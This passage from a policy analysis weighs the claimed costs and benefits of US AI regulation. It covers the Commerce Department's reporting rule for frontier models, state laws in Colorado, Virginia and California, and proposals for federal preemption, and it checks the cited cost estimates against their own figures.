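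Bullock grants that earlier studies were nearly all one-off surveys, so an open-ended duty to report would have been new. He also notes that probably only a company covered by the rule could have sued, and that none seemed inclined to. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI opposed compulsory reporting as such. Anthropic asked BIS to require reports twice a year instead of quarterly and to allow more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted limits on what BIS could collect and how it could use the answers.

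Within days of the order, Mercatus's online magazine, Discourse, published an essay that took a view close to Bullock's. *A New Executive Order Establishes Some Guideposts for AI Strategy* (2023) called the use of the Act "clearly backed by precedent and Congress". It noted that the Obama administration had used the same powers in 2012 to make telecommunications companies report their foreign hardware, and that Congress had since renewed the law twice. The essay accepted the president's authority but raised concerns about privacy and a chilling effect on industry.

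Bullock has the stronger argument on the text alone. Mehra and Chilson argue more convincingly from past practice, because a permanent duty to report differs from a survey. No court had ruled on the question before Trump rescinded the order.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wanted to amend the rule. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, its data-policy center, the Center for Data Innovation, agreed that the government needed to know more about the industry. But the center called computing power a poor measure of risk, since a model that used less of it could be more dangerous. It asked BIS to set thresholds by performance and to make adjustments for open-source projects, where many people contribute and it may be unclear who "owns" a model. The criticism of computing thresholds is sound, but a company can estimate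 the size of a training run in advance, while it has to train a model to learn how well it performs. A rule based on performance alone would give up most of the early notice BIS wanted.

### Pricing 5,000 hours

The most direct attempt to quantify the rule's burden came from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, Rinehart (2025) compared an "official" first-year figure of 333 hours per company with chatbot estimates of 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude.

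BIS never published the figure of 333 hours per company. Rinehart calculated it by dividing the agency's total of 5,000 hours by 15, the largest number of companies it expected to cover. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had done the same calculation in its comment on the rule and called the result a "maximum" for each company. It is actually the minimum average, because fewer companies would mean more hours each. The average would be 1,000 hours with five companies and 1,250 with four. The latter is more than Claude's estimate, so even the highest chatbot figure is consistent with the BIS total.

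The notice leaves out wages, but Rinehart reports two that economists used to cost a California privacy rule: a blended $56.40 an hour for office, compliance and legal staff, and $100.61 for lawyers alone. They give these annual costs per company:

| Estimate | Hours per company | At $56.40 an hour | At $100.61 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 280 | $16,000 | $28,000 |
| BIS total, 15 companies | 333 | $19,000 | $34,000 |
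| Grok | 380 | $21,000 | $38,000 |
| BIS total, 5 companies | 1,000 | $56,000 | $101,000 |
| Claude | 1,140 | $64,000 | $115,000 |

The 5,000 hours would cost the whole industry $282,000 at the lower wage and about $503,000 at the higher one. These wages are too low for AI engineers, and they exclude benefits and overhead. Rinehart also cites a much higher estimate from Peko Wan, the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who expected each developer to spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

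All these sums are small compared with the cost of training a model large enough to trigger the rule. On round assumptions for 2024 hardware, a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $139 million, before salaries and failed experiments. The highest figure in the table is less than 0.1% of that, and Wan's upper estimate is about 0.6%. If computing cost one-fifth as much, the shares would rise to about 0.4% and 3%.

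Rinehart concludes that official estimates are probably too low, but the chatbots are weak evidence for that. He asked each one to play a compliance officer and guess. Their answers for the BIS rule differ by a factor of four. One is below the figure he calls official, and another is close to it. Research that simulated 1,052 real people from interviews with them partly inspired his approach, but his chatbots had no interviews with compliance staff. He also did not test them on a rule whose true cost is known. He calls all the estimates "heroic" and offers the chatbots' answers only as a gut check. BIS could have obtained better evidence by asking the companies that answered its January 2024 survey how long it took them.

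Other reasons to doubt the 5,000-hour estimate are stronger. The Chamber said its members thought it too low, since each report would need staff from computing, model development, testing, sales forecasting and legal teams. Two other trade groups agreed, according to Rinehart. But the Chamber gave no figure of its own, and companies that would have to comply have an obvious reason to call the burden high. Federal paperwork estimates are also unreliable in general. A 2018 review of 200 of them by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found one that understated the burden by as much as $270 million and another that overstated it by more than 12 million hours.

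Counting paperwork hours also leaves out costs that may be larger. A leak from BIS could expose trade secrets, and the agency called the information "extremely sensitive". Answering the agency's questions would take engineers away from improving models. A developer might keep a model below the threshold to avoid reporting, or fear that its answers would lead to stricter rules. Nobody has estimated these effects, so they are a reason to investigate but do not prove that the rule would have done more harm than good.

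The benefits are just as uncertain, since a report prevents an accident only if someone acts on it. Even at Wan's upper figure, 15 companies would together spend about $12 million a year. The rule would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by about 1 in 8,000. Opponents could reasonably doubt that emails to BIS would achieve that, but few made this argument.

### What the critics wanted instead

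The comments found on the BIS rule came from Mercatus's allies and trade groups, not from Mercatus. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, wanted BIS to withdraw the rule as an abuse of emergency powers. The Chamber accepted the rule in principle and asked for annual reports. Rinehart wanted better estimates and acknowledged that the costs of AI regulation might be justified. Of these critics, he came closest to simply asking for cost-benefit analysis.

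Comments in other federal proceedings on AI were similarly mixed. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research center in Utah, cited Circular A-4 in its comment to a Commerce agency studying AI accountability. When the White House asked in 2025 which rules were holding AI back, ICLE and Mercatus replied. In the Mercatus comment, Stratmann (2025) asked federal agencies to give tribal governments the same treatment as states and a faster path for small AI projects. He proposed ways to track compliance costs and approval times, but the comment is not about cost-benefit analysis.

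R Street used the same opportunity to seek deregulation. Among other things, it asked Congress to let each manufacturer sell at least 100,000 self-driving vehicles a year under exemptions from federal safety standards, up from 2,500. That may well be a good idea, since the standards assume a human driver. But R Street's case for it doesn't estimate how many crashes the change would prevent or cause. A group that wants evidence for new rules should also want it for removing existing ones.

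Mercatus's main alternative to the Biden approach was *Shaping the AI Revolution* (Mittelsteadt 2024), a policy brief that Matthew Mittelsteadt wrote with Dean Ball. Mittelsteadt advised the government to build agencies that can adapt quickly, look for engineering solutions before writing rules, encourage wide use of AI, and regulate harmful conduct instead of models. The brief offers 11 options. Agencies would explain how existing law applies to AI, as the Federal Communications Commission did when it ruled that a law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices. The White House budget office or another agency would then map the overlaps and gaps. Congress would fund more staff at the national database of software vulnerabilities, scholarships for AI specialists who agree to work for the government, and research on tools to detect AI-generated content.

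Two of the options would gather information. Statistical agencies would run regular, voluntary surveys of how businesses use AI, and the government's AI Safety Institute would study particular problems such as AI-related cyberattacks. Mittelsteadt argues that poor data leads people to misunderstand or exaggerate AI's problems, and BIS gives a similar reason for wanting reports. They differ mainly over whether reporting should be mandatory. A voluntary survey works well when thousands of businesses use a technology and statisticians can adjust for those that don't reply, but it works badly when at most 15 companies matter, because a company that declines may have something to hide. The brief doesn't estimate what its options would cost, though most are modest.

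### Voluntary access and a proposed ban

Federal policy has since moved toward voluntary cooperation. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the arrangement (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026) and expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Trump had been due to sign a broader version on May 21. He held it back, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other tech industry figures (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

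Mehra's objection to section 4.2 is weak when applied to early access that developers can refuse. Yet the voluntary policy could cost more than the reporting rule. If a model would earn $1 billion a year, a 30-day wait would delay about $82 million of revenue, roughly 290 times the cost of BIS's 5,000 hours at the lower wage. A developer that gave access during its own final tests might lose nothing, and one that expected a costly delay could decline. The option to decline limits the cost to companies, but it also limits the public benefit, since a careless developer can stay out.

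The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 3, 2026, would go much further than anything Biden ordered. According to MeriTalk, it would permanently prohibit AI systems that surpass human intelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the restrictions. Common Dreams contrasts the bill with the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced the same day that would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for organizations that use AI agents.

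Congress can create a regulator without relying on the Defense Production Act, so the main complaint against section 4.2 would not apply to the Sanders-Casar bill. Some of the critics had raised other objections to a new AI agency before the bill appeared. In 2024, Thierer urged Congress to give existing agencies a chance before adding another bureaucracy or a licensing system. Mehra predicted in her brief that Congress would delegate too much power to regulators, who would depend on the largest AI companies for expertise and write rules that start-ups could not afford to follow. Both argued against having such an agency at all, and neither named a level of benefit that would justify one.

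The case for measuring costs first is much stronger for a pause than for the reporting rule. A pause would stop useful work along with dangerous work, and its cost would grow until Congress or the new agency finished writing the rules. It might also prevent a far larger loss than quarterly reports could. But cost-benefit review does not cover acts of Congress, so nobody would have to estimate the pause's cost or the loss it might prevent before it began.

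## What state AI laws are said to cost

Congress has passed no general AI law, so the states write most American AI rules. Critics say that each law burdens the firms it covers and that differences between state laws multiply the burden. The second claim holds only if complying with one state's law does little to help a firm comply with another's.

In a Cato Institute paper on opportunity costs, Joshua Levine counts both the output that firms give up now to comply and the future products that never appear. He thinks laws that regulate AI models themselves do the most damage. He contrasts Colorado's 2024 law with one Utah passed the same year, which mainly clarifies how existing law applies to AI and lets firms seek relief from rules while they experiment.

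Levine does not estimate the cost of any state law. Much of his evidence comes from Europe, where regulation is stricter and technology companies are weaker. In 2023, for example, venture capital investment in start-ups was 165% higher in the United States than in the European Union. Regulation may explain part of that gap, but Europe also has shallower capital markets and two dozen official languages, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to regulation.

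### Fifty tollbooths or one strict state

Patrick McLaughlin calls the second claim "the 50-state tollbooth problem" in his Hoover Institution podcast interview and compares AI developers to shippers on the medieval Rhine. A lord who raised his toll kept the extra revenue, while the other lords along the river shared the loss when fewer boats came. The separate tolls therefore added up to more than a single ruler would have charged. Similarly, a state legislature answers to its own voters and has little reason to count what its AI law costs people elsewhere.

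The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a firm can often reuse its paperwork, while a boat paid in full at every toll. If an assessment of an AI system cost $6,768, the figure California's economists used for a privacy risk assessment, fifty entirely separate assessments would cost $338,400. If 80% of the work carried over from state to state, the total would be about $73,000, and if one assessment satisfied every state, it would be $6,768. The patchwork argument depends on how much work carries over, which none of the estimates below measures.

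Thierer (2025) made the fullest version of the argument to a House subcommittee that September. He counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, including over 130 in New York, and warned of dozens of conflicting definitions of terms like "high risk". He also argued that companies would have to follow the most aggressive state's rules everywhere, so California or New York would in effect write national policy. These two worries partly conflict, because a company that follows California's rules nationwide complies with one standard instead of fifty. The company, and voters in other states who had no say, may still object to how strict that standard is.

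Thierer also said that the costs of state rules on the most advanced models "would outweigh any local benefits". His reasons were qualitative. He said that the effects spill across state borders and that state officials lack technical expertise and classified intelligence. He added that courts may strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce substantially outweighs its local benefits. But the Supreme Court made such challenges harder to win in 2023, when it rejected one against California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs. Several justices doubted that judges could weigh such different burdens and benefits against each other.

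### SB 1047 and the largest models

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the models down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents to the state.

Dean Ball, then at Mercatus, objected that the bill regulated the making of models instead of their harmful uses. He and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein urged Congress to override state AI safety laws with federal law. Neither argument was about what the bill would cost.

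Business groups opposed the bill on economic grounds. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) publicized a study that predicted damage to the state's economy. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress, argued that the bill discriminated against start-ups. But few start-ups spend $100 million on training a model, and $5 million of compliance work would have been at most 5% of such a training budget. A more serious worry was that developers, fearing liability, would stop releasing models that start-ups could build on. That loss could have been large, but it is very hard to measure.

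Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky ways. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

### Virginia's $290 million

Virginia's HB 2094 addressed discrimination rather than catastrophe. It would have required companies that developed or used AI for important decisions about people to assess its effects and adopt policies to manage the risks.

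Thierer (2025), in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, complained that no state agency had analyzed the bill's effect on Virginia businesses. State legislatures have no equivalent of OIRA review, and officials had estimated only the cost to the state's own budget, which was $425,475 a year for two lawyers and an investigator. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's largest business lobby, made a similar complaint when it asked the governor to veto the bill. Both were right that nobody had done the analysis, but without it Thierer also lacked a basis for his prediction that the bill could have a "profoundly deleterious effect" on innovation.

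Adam Kovacevich, who founded the industry group Chamber of Progress and once led public policy at Google, wrote in Cardinal News that complying with the Virginia bill could cost $290 million, plus more at each model update. He did not explain how he reached that figure, which is 17% of the $1.71 billion at which he valued Virginia's whole AI sector. A cost that large is hard to believe unless banks, employers and other AI users outside the sector would have paid most of it.

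National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) puts the cost to developers at nearly $30 million, about a tenth as much. Both figures could be right if users would have paid the rest. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), which campaigned against the bill, put the cost to a small business at between $10,000 and $500,000 a year. That range is too wide for a legislator to have told whether the bill would be a minor burden on small firms or a threat to them.

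According to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination*, Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed Virginia's AI bill on March 24, 2025, calling it "burdensome", although many saw it as friendlier to business than Colorado's law.

### How 1% became 40,000 jobs

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, was the first broad state law of this kind. A business that used high-risk AI to help decide who got a job, a loan, a home or medical care would have had to manage the risk of discrimination, assess the system every year, tell people about it and let them appeal. Developers would have had to document their training data and the system's known limits. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) put the maximum civil penalty at $20,000 per violation. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees would have been exempt from the risk assessments, according to S&P Global.

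The best-known estimate of its cost is 40,000 jobs and $7 billion of economic output in 2030. It comes from *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a study for the Common Sense Institute. Business and community leaders founded the institute, which describes itself as "a leading voice for free enterprise".

For their estimate, Young and colleagues assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six sectors: finance, real estate, health care, education, insurance and legal services. They entered the increase into REMI, a commercial model of regional economies, in which higher costs lead to higher prices, lost business and fewer jobs. Health care accounted for about 13,300 of the projected job losses, real estate for 11,000 and finance for nearly 10,000.

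The results depend almost entirely on the 1% assumption. The study calls it "highly conservative" but offers no survey of firms or count of compliance hours to support it. The authors chose it partly because data were scarce and partly to show the effect of even a small burden. But 1% of a hospital's production costs includes 1% of what it spends on nurses, drugs and buildings, not just on software. Assuming 0.5% instead would probably have cut the estimated job losses by about half.

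Another calculation in the same study is based more closely on actual spending. Companies spend an average of $2,810 per employee on human resources each year, including $236 (8.4%) on technology. The study assumed that the law would raise that technology spending by 10%, or about $24 per employee. This came to $99.4 million across the state, which the model converted into 1,480 lost jobs in 2030. At the same ratio, 40,000 lost jobs would imply a direct cost of around $2.7 billion a year. The human resources estimate is too low for the whole law because it leaves out lending, insurance and medical decisions, but compliance in those areas would have to cost about 26 times as much as in human resources to make up the difference.

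The Common Sense Institute (2025) study also modeled effects on AI developers, and its results vary even more:

| Assumed effect of the law | Jobs lost in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Growth in venture investment falls 17% | 328 |
| Growth in venture investment falls 39.6% | 764 |
| Human resources technology costs rise 10% | 1,480 |
| Tech sector's contribution to GDP growth falls 40% | 30,359 |
| Production costs rise 1% in six sectors | about 40,000 |

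The 17% and 39.6% come from research on European venture capital after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law. The 39.6% was the fall in the amount raised in an average deal. The study then applied roughly the same percentage to the whole technology sector's contribution to Colorado's growth, which multiplied its estimate of job losses by 40. The European finding does not justify that step. The resulting estimates of 30,000 lost jobs and $5.5 billion in lost GDP reappeared in a column that the Colorado Chamber (2026) carried that June, after the state had repealed the law.

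None of these figures includes benefits. By its own account, the study generally does not address effects on consumers. The choice of assumption greatly changes how large the benefits must be for a law to break even. Colorado has about six million residents, so a cost of $99.4 million a year is about $17 per resident, and $2.7 billion is about $450. A legislator could easily think that protection from unfair automated decisions was worth $17 per resident a year but not $450.

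For the U.S. Chamber, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) then used REMI to apply Colorado's requirements to the whole country and estimated a loss of 92,000 jobs from slower AI investment by small businesses. In a second scenario, productivity fell by 1% and the country lost up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030. They cite the 1% as a projection by the Common Sense Institute, but the institute had borrowed it as an assumption from a brief on Florida by the James Madison Institute (2025), a free-market think tank. By the Common Sense Institute's account, the same 1% drop would cost Florida alone $38 billion. It is hard to see how the whole country could lose only about $16 billion more, unless the two models cover different periods or sectors.

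The cost of Colorado's law to the state government was also hard to predict. Legislative analysts at first assumed that the law would not apply to any existing state computer system. But software companies then built generative AI into many ordinary products, so officials had to catalog those systems and evaluate their risk, according to a later fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly. This is better evidence that early estimates can be too low than anything in the REMI results.

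The law never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops several of the original's main requirements, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law still requires documentation and gives people rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

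### California's official estimate

California requires its agencies, but not its legislature, to assess the economic effects of major rules. When the state's privacy agency proposed rules on automated decisions, it therefore had to commission an assessment. Under the rules, businesses would have to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions about them, such as lending or hiring, and let them opt out. The agency had an interest in seeing its rules survive, but economists from a Berkeley consulting firm and California State University conducted the assessment.

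According to Rinehart, the economists counted 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law and assumed that a quarter, half or all of them would have to comply. They assumed each would need 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810. The six combinations run from $286 million to $1.7 billion and average $835 million, the official estimate of the first-year cost. Later years would cost $125 million to $250 million each. The hours were the economists' own judgment, informed by what industry experts had told them about related rules. That is thin evidence, but a critic can at least see each assumption and change it.

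Rinehart objects to the averaging, reasoning that if a rule is meant to apply to every business, the main estimate should assume that every business complies. He has a point, but his ten-year totals are wrong. Using the official numbers, he puts the cost of the rules on automated decisions at $18 billion to $28 billion. But costs of $835 million in the first year and $250 million in each of the next nine add up to only $3.1 billion before discounting. At his discount rate of 2%, the range should be about $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion, so he seems to have misplaced a decimal point. His preferred estimate, which assumes full compliance, should likewise be about $3 billion to $5 billion instead of $31 billion to $49 billion.

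This case comes closest of the four to what Mercatus scholars ask for. The assessment by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) covers innovation, competition and new businesses, as well as benefits to residents' health, safety and welfare. The agency narrowed the rules before completing them in September 2025. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from January 2027.

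Crenshaw and Richards put the cost of the algorithm rule at over half a billion dollars. They also warn that California's rules will cost its small businesses nearly $16,000 a year and make a coffee shop owner hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. But the privacy law applies mainly to companies with more than about $26 million in annual revenue or with data on at least 100,000 people or households, and few coffee shops meet either threshold.

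### What the totals leave out

None of the industry estimates include the harm to people whom a faulty algorithm turns down for a job or a loan. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, blame AI companies for harms that include lost jobs, strained energy supplies and psychosis among users, but they don't estimate the cost of those harms either.

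Thierer argued in Virginia that discrimination is already illegal, whether or not a computer is involved. If so, a new law would add less protection than its supporters expect. But applicants can't easily sue over software they don't know about, and telling them about it was one of the main purposes of Colorado's law. An analyst would have to estimate how many more unfair decisions people would discover and correct, and none of these studies includes such an estimate.

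Another reply is that most bills fail. Levine reports that legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024 and governors signed fewer than 100, some of which only set up studies or banned fake pornography. Thierer's count of 1,000 pending bills is therefore a poor measure of the rules that companies must obey. The number enacted is also a poor measure, since one California law can affect more companies than a dozen laws that only set up study commissions.

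Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press that state lawmakers had retreated from broad bills after governors vetoed or derailed them. They were instead proposing narrower ones on children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI and the prevention of catastrophes. Each of these probably costs less than Colorado's original law would have, but many narrow laws could still create the patchwork that McLaughlin fears.

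### Preemption without an impact analysis

Most of these critics favor federal preemption. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Supporters in the Senate briefly considered a shorter pause with more exemptions, according to the R Street Institute's *Congress has fresh chance to address AI governance*, but the Senate voted on July 1 to remove the provision. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) calls the vote a clear rejection but sees lasting pressure to centralize authority. Some of that pressure comes from large technology companies, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected to keep seeking freedom from state rules.

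That December, Trump turned to an executive order, in which he complained of "50 different regulatory regimes" and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Like Mehra's case against Biden's order, this objection concerns the president's authority. The dispute was still unresolved on December 2, 2026, when a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate argued over it on a panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

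Thierer's plan is narrower than the moratorium. Congress would bar states from regulating frontier models and from requiring audits or impact assessments for algorithmic bias. States could still punish harmful uses of AI under their general laws. A federal working group would develop common definitions for the areas that states continued to regulate.

Nobody seems to have given either version the cost-benefit analysis that critics demand of AI rules. The U.S. Chamber's figures of 92,000 and 713,000 jobs come closest to an estimate of what preemption would save, but they leave out the extra cost of having fifty different laws, which is the reason for preemption. The Chamber modeled the same Colorado-style burden across the whole country, so a federal law as strict as Colorado's would destroy just as many jobs in its model.

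A proper analysis would begin with the laws that states would otherwise pass and enforce. It would subtract the protection residents lose from the compliance costs companies save, and also count the lost chance to learn from different states trying different rules. Colorado legislators came to regret a law and replaced it before it took effect, as defenders of state experiments would hope. But businesses had spent two years preparing for rules that never took effect, and the Colorado Chamber blames the law for driving technology companies out of the state.

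The analysis would also have to compare alternatives. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends strong federal standards that preserve state authority. States could also agree to accept one another's assessments, which would remove much of the duplicated paperwork without removing anyone's protection. Thierer's common definitions might also remove some of it, and Congress could adopt them without preempting any state law.

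Even committed supporters of preemption oppose some deals to secure it. In June 2026 the White House was reportedly considering a deal in which technology companies would back a package of online safety bills in return for some preemption of state AI laws. In the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills*, Josh Withrow and Thierer urged the companies to refuse.
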